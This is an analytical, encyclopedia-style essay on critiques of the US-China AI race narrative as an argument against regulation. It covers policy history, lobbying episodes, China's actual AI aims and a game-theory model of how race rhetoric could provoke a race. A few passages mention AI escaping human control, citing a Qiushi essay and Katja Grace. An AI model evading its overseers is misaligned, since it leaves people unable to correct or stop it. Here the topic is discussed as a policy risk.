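# Critiques of the US-China AI race as an argument against regulation

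## The case for treating AI as a race with China

American and Chinese companies lead the world in building the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and since about 2017 American officials, executives and investors have described the two countries as rivals in a race. The AI race narrative is the claim that the United States and China are competing to win at AI, that losing would be disastrous, and that policy must put winning first. Many who accept it conclude that rules on American AI companies would slow them down and let China win. Some scholars and policy researchers disagree, including the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. They argue that the race is exaggerated, that talk of it benefits companies that want fewer rules, and that believing in a race may cause one. The dispute tends to mix three questions: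 who gains from the argument, whether its claims about China are true, and whether regulation would make the United States lose its lead.

Some people who see AI as a race with China expect it to surpass human scientists within a few years. Others consider that prospect a distraction, and the two groups want quite different things from the government.

### How the race entered American policy

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* dates American alarm to 2017, when China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) to advise on a response. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the 15-member commission, which included executives from Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, according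 to Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021). The commission delivered its 750-page report in March 2021.

In October 2022 the Biden administration limited sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and some other countries. Officials repeatedly widened these export controls over the next two years, adding more chips, tools and Chinese companies to the restricted lists, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts.

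On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which had required companies to report basic safety information. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model whose quality surprised many Americans. In July the White House published its AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race". It opens by describing the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and its measures include removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, speeding up the construction of data centres and buying more AI for the government.

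Policy has since moved in more than one direction. By March 2026 Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had approval from both governments to sell advanced chips to China, as Munis reported in *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (2026). Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May. In June the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, to suspend foreign users' access to two of them, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). As 2026 ends, the federal government talks of dominance while taking a growing role in overseeing frontier models, the most capable AI systems.

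### The argument in four steps

Few people set the whole argument out in one place. Assembled from its main proponents, it runs as follows:

1. China is a serious competitor and means to lead in AI.
2. AI will decide economic and military power.
3. An authoritarian victory would be far worse than an American one.
4. Regulation slows the United States and does not slow China.

**China as a competitor.** NSCAI's *Final Report* is the most official statement of this claim. It states that "China possesses the might, talent, and ambition" to overtake the United States within a decade, and that America's technological predominance was under threat for the first time since the Second World War. The report calls China "an AI peer in many areas and an AI leader in some applications" (quoted in The Washington Times, 2021), but does not consider it ahead overall.

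More recent versions of the argument rest on the narrowing gap between the two countries' best models. In the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026), Michael Rosen of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, cites an April 2026 Stanford study which found that China had "nearly erased any U.S. lead", with the best American model ahead of its Chinese counterpart by 2.7%. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) puts the American lead at several months or more. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, which it says have world-class talent, cheap energy and plenty of data but are held back by a shortage of chips. It argues that they have stayed close by getting around export controls and by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

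Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more conditional claim in his June 2024 manuscript *Situational Awareness*. He conceded that Chinese models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American laboratories, but he worried about what would happen once the Chinese Communist Party "wakes up to AGI". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, he describes China's route to parity as "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms". China had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total, and it could already make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, a widely used AI processor. He also thought security at American laboratories was so poor that Chinese spies could take the algorithms. Someone can therefore hold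 this first claim without believing that Beijing is racing today, as long as they think it could start and catch up fast.

**AI as the source of power.** Aschenbrenner also gives the boldest reason for the second claim. He expects AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, AI much smarter than the smartest humans, because AI systems would take over AI research. Billions of automated scientists and engineers could make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

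Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could give as large a military advantage as the US-led coalition had over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and ample time to dig in, but the coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years and destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. A lead on superintelligence, he argues, might even let its holder find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons before anyone could launch them. Such a lead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could lastingly dominate every rival.

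A milder version of the claim doesn't depend on superintelligence. The NSCAI commissioners argued only that advances in AI build on one another and so "confer significant first-mover advantages". Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank, told a House committee in April 2026 that AI would transform "every industry, every battlefield, and every government". He predicted that the side with the best models and infrastructure would probably win the century.

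**Why the winner's politics matter.** Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, is the best-known proponent of the third claim. In a June 2023 essay on the firm's website, he dismissed fears that AI would kill people, ruin society, destroy jobs or deepen inequality, and argued that "the single greatest risk of AI is that China wins global AI dominance". He wrote that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as a means of "authoritarian population control" and intends to spread that model abroad through 5G networks, Belt and Road loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. He closed with the words "We win, they lose", as Fortune (2023) reported, after proposing the strategy he credits with winning the Cold War for Ronald Reagan.

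Andreessen says little about why such a victory would be worse than earlier dictatorships. Aschenbrenner and Anthropic argue that AI could make a dictatorship permanent. Repressive governments have always needed many people to watch, arrest and shoot others, and those people can refuse or rebel. AI could replace them. A ruler with obedient robotic police, automated surveillance and reliable lie detection would have no coup or uprising to fear. Aschenbrenner says his case does not rest on American values being better. He admits he does not know what the right values are, and he wants to preserve a political order that can find and correct its own mistakes.

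Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out a strategy based on the same fear in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He called it an "entente" and credited it to a draft from RAND, a policy research organisation. A coalition of democracies would scale up AI quickly while restricting its rivals' access to chips. According to Transformer's summary, the coalition would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they moved towards liberal democracy, and those that refused would face its superior, AI-equipped military. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the idea, but he acknowledged in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that it was gaining ground among people working on national security, on AI safety and in the technology industry.

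**Regulation as a handicap.** Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, made the fourth claim when he announced a Senate hearing in May 2025. He argued that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European style regulations". In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors who oppose the race narrative, quote Cruz and Vice President JD Vance, who worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

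The argument is that an American safety rule costs American developers time and money, while Chinese laboratories can carry on as before. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, made this complaint after DeepSeek released R1, saying that Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Andreessen had already argued that companies large and small should build AI aggressively and without government interference, according to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, though he also opposed letting big companies use claims about AI risk to shut out competitors. Industry groups have since made the same case against state AI laws.

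The four claims are stronger together. If AI were an ordinary industry, a government could weigh a few months of delay for compliance work against the harm that the rule prevents. Aschenbrenner thinks that in a fast enough takeoff a lead of "mere months" could be decisive. Anyone who agrees, and who also believes that an authoritarian winner could never be dislodged, will find almost any delay too dangerous. Aschenbrenner does not think a treaty would solve the problem, because a country that broke it in secret could gain an overwhelming advantage before anyone caught it, and the temptation to try would be too strong.

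### Two races with opposite chip policies

Proponents of the narrative agree that the United States must win but disagree about what that means. Some describe a race to AGI, in which the first country to build it turns its lead into lasting dominance. Others describe a diffusion race, won by the country whose chips, models and standards the world adopts. Sacks defined victory in the second way: "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's".

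The difference matters most when a Chinese company wants to buy American chips. If the race is to build AGI first, every advanced processor that Nvidia sells to a Chinese laboratory helps a rival, and the United States should refuse the sale. The Biden administration based its controls on this reasoning once its officials began to take AGI seriously, and Anthropic still makes the same argument. The company cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It says tighter controls could help secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

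If the goal is adoption, the same sale looks like a success because it ties a Chinese customer to American hardware and takes business from Huawei. Sacks has argued that Chinese AI running on American chips is better for the United States than a Chinese chip industry created by embargoes. Nvidia, which earns money from the sales, has called export controls "misguided" and says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, dismissed the other side's main premise, that AGI is imminent, as "a distraction".

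The US government has not chosen between them. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed for China to comply with earlier rules. In May it withdrew a Biden-era framework for controlling chip exports worldwide, and by March 2026 it was letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. Republicans in Congress were uneasy, and Senator Jim Banks of Indiana has sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would make chipmakers offer their advanced products to American customers first and obtain a licence before exporting them to "countries of concern".

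Both versions of the case, including Anthropic's, favor spreading American AI outside China. Anthropic counts global distribution as one of four fronts in the contest, along with model capability, domestic adoption, and political stability, and it ranks capability first. It objects to the word "race" because the word suggests a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, whereas Anthropic expects a continuing struggle for advantage.

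### Accepting the contest without rejecting rules

None of the first three claims mentions regulation, and several people who hold them want more of it. The clearest case is Amodei, who has pressed for years to keep China behind, but whose June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for binding rules, modeled on American aviation safety, that would let the government block the release of a dangerous system. The NSCAI commissioners recommended an industrial policy, meaning government support for chosen industries through funding, purchasing, permits and trade measures. They wanted $32 billion a year for non-military AI research by 2026 and a domestic chip industry at least two generations ahead of China's. They also asked for stronger oversight of the government's own use of AI. Export controls are a form of regulation too, and most of the companies that lose sales to them are American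 or from allied countries.

Aschenbrenner complains that permits and environmental reviews delay American power plants, but he also values a lead over China partly because it would leave time for caution. He writes that with a two-month lead the United States would rush and have no margin for safety, while with a two-year lead it could stop for six months at a critical moment to check that its systems were under control. Anthropic similarly argues that governments may hesitate to pass safety rules when a rival is close behind.

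Competition with China is a reason to oppose regulation only if the rules would slow American developers significantly, the American lead is too small to absorb the delay, and China is unlikely to accept comparable limits.

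## The charge that companies use the race to resist regulation

The oldest criticism of the AI race narrative is about who promotes it. In 2019 the AI Now Institute observed that the loudest warnings of an "AI arms race" with China came from technology companies and the American defence establishment. They used the warnings to win support for faster development and to resist calls for a slower pace and stronger legal protections.

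### How AI Now's argument grew

AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) develops the point, arguing that an occasional talking point had by then become an institution. NSCAI, the congressional commission that Eric Schmidt chaired, closed in October 2021. That same month Schmidt launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a privately funded group with the same leadership and goals.

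AI Now found that people cited the race to argue against regulation in two areas, antitrust and privacy. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, responded to concerns about the company's size by saying that Chinese companies "are not going to be broken up". AI Now replied that Beijing had since gone after its own giants, including Alibaba and Tencent. China fined those companies but did not break them up, so Sandberg's prediction held, though Chinese firms were clearly not as free from regulation as her comparison implied.

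A vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce warned in 2022 that a proposed federal privacy law could make American companies less competitive in a "global race with China". AI Now pointed to China's growing body of data protection law, but did not claim that Beijing enforces it well.

The third area was industrial policy, where companies wanted more from the government. The AI Now Institute said the race was perhaps "the single most productive argument" for public spending on AI and chips. Its main example was the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers around the country shared computing power and data. Supporters said it would democratise AI, but the government would have rented the computers from the few companies that already dominated the field. AI Now also saw a contradiction in contrasting American free enterprise with China's command economy and then asking the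 US government to plan and fund an industry.

By 2025 this third strand had become the main one. AI Now Institute's *AI's False Gods* (2025) describes an "AI arms race 2.0", in which companies gain investment, subsidies and export controls from the argument, as well as lighter rules. The institute dates the change to the Biden administration, which made it easier to build data centres, with some conditions on clean energy and security. Trump kept the support but dropped conditions. Chen's *The Big AI State* (2026), a brief for the research group Data & Society, likewise treats deregulation as only one part of the Trump administration's approach, alongside an industrial policy aimed at technological dominance.

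The wider charge fits the facts better than the original one, since companies plainly want some kinds of government involvement. But it is harder to test, because almost anything the US government does about AI will help some company, so a critic can almost always find a beneficiary afterwards.

### "When the Chips Are Down"

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim tried to document the pattern in an April 2026 paper, "When the Chips Are Down". The paper compares what technology companies said about China with what they were asking for at the time, and follows people and money between companies, foundations and government. Its evidence includes newspaper advertisements, white papers, congressional testimony and submissions to government. Liu's article for Transformer, which Hashim edits, is based largely on the paper.

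Liu describes how different groups have used much the same story about a race with China to ask for different things. From 2018, consumer technology companies used it to argue against oversight. Defence contractors then used it to seek military business. Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and in 2022 his company won a $249 million Pentagon deal. Under Biden, people worried about AGI used the race to argue for export controls. Under Trump, investors and companies with close ties to the White House have used it to argue for fewer rules and more exports.

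Political spending by the AI industry has also grown. In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised over $100 million. It opposes policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

Liu grants that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. The article discloses that its publisher's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also funded two of the research organisations that Liu credits with shaping Biden's chip policy.

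### Five episodes

**Zuckerberg's notes, 2018.** In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. The scandal had nothing to do with China, but his notes, captured by an Associated Press photographer, included a reply in case anyone proposed breaking up the company: "US tech companies key asset for America; break up strengthens Chinese companies." He also said at the hearing that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

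Zuckerberg still makes the argument. In an August 2026 essay, he stresses the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026).

In September 2021 a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook published a paper arguing that antitrust bills in the House endangered national security. The group objected that one bill would have restricted acquisitions by big American companies but not by their foreign rivals, and that another could have forced American companies to share data with foreign ones.

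Twelve former senior security officials then signed a letter along similar lines. According to the AI Now Institute, Politico found that all twelve had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies. This finding matters more than Zuckerberg's notes. Everyone knew whose interests Zuckerberg represented, but the letter carried weight because its signatories seemed to be speaking as independent experts. The complaint about acquisitions still needed an answer, regardless of who made it.

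California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers of the most powerful AI models to test them for safety before release. According to Transformer, Andreessen Horowitz paid for a campaign website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Eight Democratic members of Congress made a different argument against the bill, writing to Governor Gavin Newsom that they feared for "the innovation economy of California".

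Anthropic, among the firmest advocates of keeping China behind, first opposed the bill and then said that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Newsom vetoed it. His main stated objection was that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them.

In 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI sent a document that mentions China more than 30 times and, by Liu's reading, invokes it in every proposal. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI and looser copyright limits on training data, all to beat China.

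The request about data centres is more convincing than the one about copyright, because data centre capacity limits how much AI a country can build and run. The copyright request is convincing only if paying for training data would seriously set back American developers, and a company that publishers are suing has a reason to make that request besides competition with China.

Liu also repeats a New Yorker report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch".

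**The postponed order, 2026.** In spring 2026 Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its skill at hacking, and the White House drafted an executive order in response. Most of the draft dealt with strengthening the government's own computer systems. Under one section, the government would invite developers to give security agencies early access to their most capable models, for up to 90 days before release. Participation was voluntary, and the draft expressly ruled out any licensing requirement.

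Trump planned to sign the AI executive order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already flying to Washington. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," Trump told reporters, adding that he did not want to get in the way of that lead. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who had left his post as AI czar in March, had phoned Trump that morning. Sacks reportedly argued that voluntary review would become licensing, slow American companies and let China take the lead. Days earlier, Sacks had indicated that he would not oppose the plan, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026).

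Accounts differ on who else was involved. Semafor named Elon Musk and Zuckerberg among those who had persuaded the White House. Musk called a similar Washington Post report false and said that Trump had spoken to him only after declining to sign. Meta said much the same about Zuckerberg, The Jakarta Post (2026) reported.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies whose models the order would mainly have covered, both favoured it. The best-documented opponent was Sacks, an investor who no longer held office. He has put money into several AI companies, but his views on regulation are also long-standing and public.

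### How often the argument wins

If the race narrative reliably defeated regulation, rules should fail when opponents invoke it, and quite a few have. The antitrust bills of 2021, the federal privacy bill of 2022 and California's SB 1047 never became law. Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but he had promised to do so during his campaign, so when Sacks pointed to DeepSeek's R1, he was defending a decision Trump had already made.

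The argument has not always succeeded. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz and others tried to put a long moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill, arguing partly that a patchwork of state rules would hold the country back against China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

Most of those senators still worried about China. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who helped lead the effort to remove the moratorium, had said at a hearing in May that "we want to win against China", which Gilad Abiri's essay *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites as an example of the race framing. Many of her colleagues wanted to protect state laws on children's safety or performers' likenesses, or objected to the federal government overriding the states at all. The dispute continued after the vote, and in December 2025 Trump issued an executive order on federal pre-emption of state AI laws, as the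 law firm Lathrop GPM notes. California had already passed a narrower safety law, SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047.

Trump signed the postponed order privately on 2 June, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The main change cut the early access period from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The opening section of the signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), still attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and the order still bars mandatory licensing.

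The appeal to China therefore led to a short delay and a much shorter review. The shorter review was not a trivial concession. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the order, acknowledge that 90 days is a real drawback in a fast-moving field and that the government might lack the staff to examine every model in time. They also regard voluntary review as the most this administration will accept. If they are right, the race argument's larger success is the absence of any binding federal rule.

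On 29 September 2026, the administration went further by concluding the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies.

In these cases, the argument did better away from a recorded vote. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 after the legislature passed it, the president postponed the May order after a phone call, and the antitrust and privacy bills died without reaching the floor of either chamber. When senators had to vote publicly on the moratorium, almost none defended it. There are too few cases to be confident about this pattern, and each has other possible explanations. The privacy bill, for example, ran into a dispute over whether it should override stronger state laws. Heavy lobbying also tends to work best out of public view, whether or not the lobbyists mention China.

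Public opinion may help explain the Senate vote. Kahn reports that in a May 2026 poll of Republican voters, 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to be able to block those that threaten national security. The poll was conducted by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. In those questions, as reported, the institute did not ask voters to weigh safety against falling behind China.

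A 2025 survey by Gallup and SCSP came closer, finding that 80% of Americans wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. SCSP is Schmidt's organisation, so it is unlikely to have designed the survey to undermine the race narrative. Even so, agreeing to slower development in general is easier than agreeing to let China win, and support might fall if a pollster put the choice that way.

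### What a motive can prove

The obvious reply to AI Now is that a claim can be true even if the speaker benefits from it. Zuckerberg may have been protecting Facebook and also been right about Chinese facial recognition. If China is about to overtake the United States in a technology that will decide the balance of power, it does not matter that Andreessen Horowitz would profit from lighter rules.

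It is also hard to tell a self-interested argument from a sincere one. OpenAI's repeated mentions of China look like a sales technique, but someone who believed that everything depended on beating China would also bring it up in every proposal. Leopold Aschenbrenner started an investment fund shortly after publishing his warnings about AGI, and it now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, much of it in energy, chips and data centres. The fund could suggest a motive for the warnings, but it could equally show that he believed them enough to invest accordingly.

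Chip controls are the biggest problem for the simplest version of the charge, that the industry invented the race purely for its own benefit. The controls followed from the race narrative and cost American companies sales. The AI Now Institute concedes that the new arms race is "a double-edged sword" for firms such as Nvidia and Oracle, which were deeply unhappy about losing markets. A trade group that represents Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has also opposed tighter controls.

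Critics can still make a narrower charge, that companies choose the version of the race narrative that suits them, even if they did not invent it. Anthropic wants to deny chips to the Chinese laboratories it competes with, while Nvidia wants to sell chips to them. Nvidia also promotes "sovereign AI", the idea that each country should build its own AI industry, which would bring it new customers. A company's commercial interests predict fairly well which version of the race it believes in, though they explain less well why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the May order.

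Evidence of this kind is a good reason to discount testimony and look for independent facts. It is most useful when someone hid an interest, as with the officials' letter, or when a position changes but the stated reasons stay the same. AI Now gives the example of Altman, who told Congress that regulation was "essential" and fifteen months later was lobbying against a minor safety provision. He may have changed his mind, and Chinese models did improve in the meantime. Evidence about Altman cannot show whether they improved enough to justify the change, which depends on facts about China.

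## Whether China is racing, and whether race talk could make it do so

Worry about race talk predates the current AI boom. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished three dangers. Race rhetoric could do harm even if nobody was racing, because it makes rivals feel insecure and hinders co-operation. A real race would push developers to cut corners on safety and governance, and might lead to conflict. Victory would concentrate power in whichever group won. The paper did not treat the race as wholly imaginary, noting that companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers and that China had announced ambitious goals for global leadership.

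Ó hÉigeartaigh has since made a bolder claim about the story that China is racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", an essay that appeared in 2025 and later as a book chapter, he concludes that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he calls it plausible that AI could one day give the leading country a decisive strategic advantage, letting it hold its lead indefinitely. But he disputes that China is already pursuing such an advantage.

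He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher on Chinese AI policy, set out their evidence in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, an essay for The Wire China. They write that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt AGI is imminent and think today's methods are a promising step towards it but will probably fall short. China's leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it at all. They want AI to help move the economy away from low-cost exports. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke do see a race to AGI among American companies, which are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it and use the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation.

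This argument is about the race to AGI. China is plainly competing in the diffusion race, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke describe how it promotes open models that developers around the world can build on. Their evidence therefore counts against Leopold Aschenbrenner's version of the race narrative much more than against David Sacks's.

### China's plans and its companies

Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's fullest statement of its AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Like the 2015 Internet+ plan, it aims to spread a technology through existing industries, in this case to boost growth and cope with demographic problems. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says only that China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". That phrase is ambiguous, because the Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial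 intelligence", which suggests wide use more than superhuman ability. The country's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

An expert from China said much the same at a meeting in Tokyo, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*. The expert said there was some interest in AGI, but it was not driving Party policy or the decisions of the entrepreneurs and local governments that fund much of Chinese AI.

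The government has also made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would have to. Chinese developers have less money than American ones. Transformer reports that Zhipu, one of the best-known Chinese AI start-ups, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because China has much richer technology companies than Zhipu. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years, though American companies still spend far more.

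China's low spending may reflect limited resources as well as its intentions. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, an AI safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on scale would make little sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. If the chip shortage is holding them back, they might behave differently once it eases.

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they aim to build AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called it the company's primary objective. Critics of the race narrative sometimes give these statements less weight than government plans, but the American effort also began in private companies, years before the White House took much interest. Some prominent Chinese scientists favor a different route to AGI from Silicon Valley's. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute devoted to building AGI,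 doubts that scaling up language models will be enough and argues that true AGI must be able to interact with the physical world.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, treated the question as open in April 2025, when it ran a debate titled "Is China racing to AGI?". The critics' view that Beijing is practical and unexcited about AI has since become harder to defend. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026). A government that saw AI only as a general-purpose technology like electricity would have less reason to restrict its export. Still, the draft is fairly mild, since it exempts technology already public through open-source releases, and the commerce ministry said that most AI technology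 would remain freely exportable.

In November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. The journal evidently now takes superintelligence seriously, but the essay treats it as a danger to govern. A country that feared losing control of AI would have reason both to avoid a race and to worry about coming second.

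### What public documents cannot settle

Chinese plans set out what ministries, provinces and companies should work on. They would not mention a secret programme, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "at any rate in public". An effort on the scale of the American laboratories' would be hard to hide, because it would need huge numbers of chips, a great deal of electricity and many of the country's best researchers. A smaller one, or a military one that borrowed from commercial laboratories, might escape notice for some time.

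Documents also don't show what leaders would do in a situation they have not yet faced. Aschenbrenner expected Beijing to start racing only once it "wakes up to AGI", so a national plan that leaves AGI out is what he would have predicted before then. The evidence on China's current aims is good enough to reject the claim that it is running a state-led race to AGI today, but it is a much weaker guide to what China will do in 2028.

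Both Aschenbrenner and the critics believe that China could begin to race. He thinks it will do so for its own reasons, as the power of the technology becomes obvious, while they fear that American talk of a race will persuade it to.

### How talk could start a race

The critics' fear recurs throughout *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology by Verity Harding, Aleksei Turobov and colleagues at the University of Cambridge. Harding, a former head of policy at DeepMind, calls the arms race framing "a self-fulfilling prophecy", according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*. She argues that leaders who believe they are in a life-or-death race to a finish line will act accordingly, and because nobody knows where the line is, they will never feel safe slowing down or helping anyone else. Lawrence Freedman, a historian of war, adds that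 domestic pressure can lock states into such competitions as firmly as any real threat from abroad.

A simple example with invented numbers shows when this could happen. Two countries each choose whether to race or hold back, and the table shows what one of them receives.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome for both is mutual restraint, which gives each of them 4, so a country should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. If it expects its rival to race, it should race too, because racing would then give it 2 and holding back would give it 0. Its choice therefore depends on how likely it thinks a race is.

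If the rival races with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4(1 − *p*) on average, and racing is worth 3(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 3 − *p*. The two are equal when *p* is one third. If Beijing puts the chance of an American race at 20%, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so it holds back. If speeches in Washington raise its estimate to 50%, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so it races, even though no American laboratory has done anything new. American officials would then see China racing and take this as evidence that they had been right.

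Beijing could base such an estimate on many statements by American officials and advisers. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, and Donald Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues note.

If racing alone is worth 5 in the example instead of 3, rhetoric no longer matters, because each country does better by racing whatever it believes about the other. Racing gets it 5 rather than 4 if the rival holds back, and 2 rather than 0 if the rival races. Both therefore race and end up with 2, when they could have had 4. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, attribute this view of the US-China contest to those who favour racing, and reject it.

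The difference between 3 and 5 corresponds to belief in a decisive strategic advantage. Amadori and colleagues describe this as the view that even a small lead in automated AI research keeps growing until the leader can stop every other AI programme by force or threat. If that is right, winning alone is worth more than any shared arrangement, and calmer speeches would not stop a race.

There are good reasons to doubt that the advantage would last. An article in Lawfare points out that new weapons have usually given a country only a temporary edge, because others with the means to build them soon did so. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that Chinese AI laboratories are close enough behind to follow an American breakthrough quickly, so superintelligence would give the United States a monopoly only if it were decisive at once. Aschenbrenner would reply that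 a few months might be enough in a fast takeoff. Nobody has seen such a takeoff, so this disagreement is hard to settle in advance.

Rhetoric can also change how much a country thinks winning is worth. When American executives and officials say that the first country to build AGI will dominate the world permanently, they give Chinese leaders a reason to think they are in the second game and not, as they had thought, the first. This is arguably more dangerous than making them more suspicious of American intentions, because reassurance about those intentions would no longer help. Grace Werner warned in Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* that if China took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously, it might act pre-emptively.

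The researcher Katja Grace argued in Time in 2023 that the winner of the race may be AI itself. Suppose, in the example, that any race carries some chance that AI escapes human control and leaves both countries with nothing. If that chance is more than one in five, the 5 for racing alone is worth less on average than the 4 for both holding back. Holding back is then again the best reply to a rival that holds back, and each side's best choice again depends on what it believes about the other. So the case against racing can survive even if a controlled superintelligence would give its owner lasting dominance, provided the risk of losing control is high enough and both governments believe it is.

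They might not. Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, two of the Americans who have done most to promote competition with China, wrote with Dan Hendrycks that fear of a rival could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control". The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker with two options, but a real government can race a little, or race through companies it only partly controls.

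### Signs of an effect in Beijing

There is very little direct evidence that American race talk has changed Chinese behaviour. The most specific comes from Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, who was in Shanghai for the World AI Conference in July 2025 when the White House published its Action Plan. Transformer reports that at one meeting, a Chinese participant said the plan, with its opening line about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

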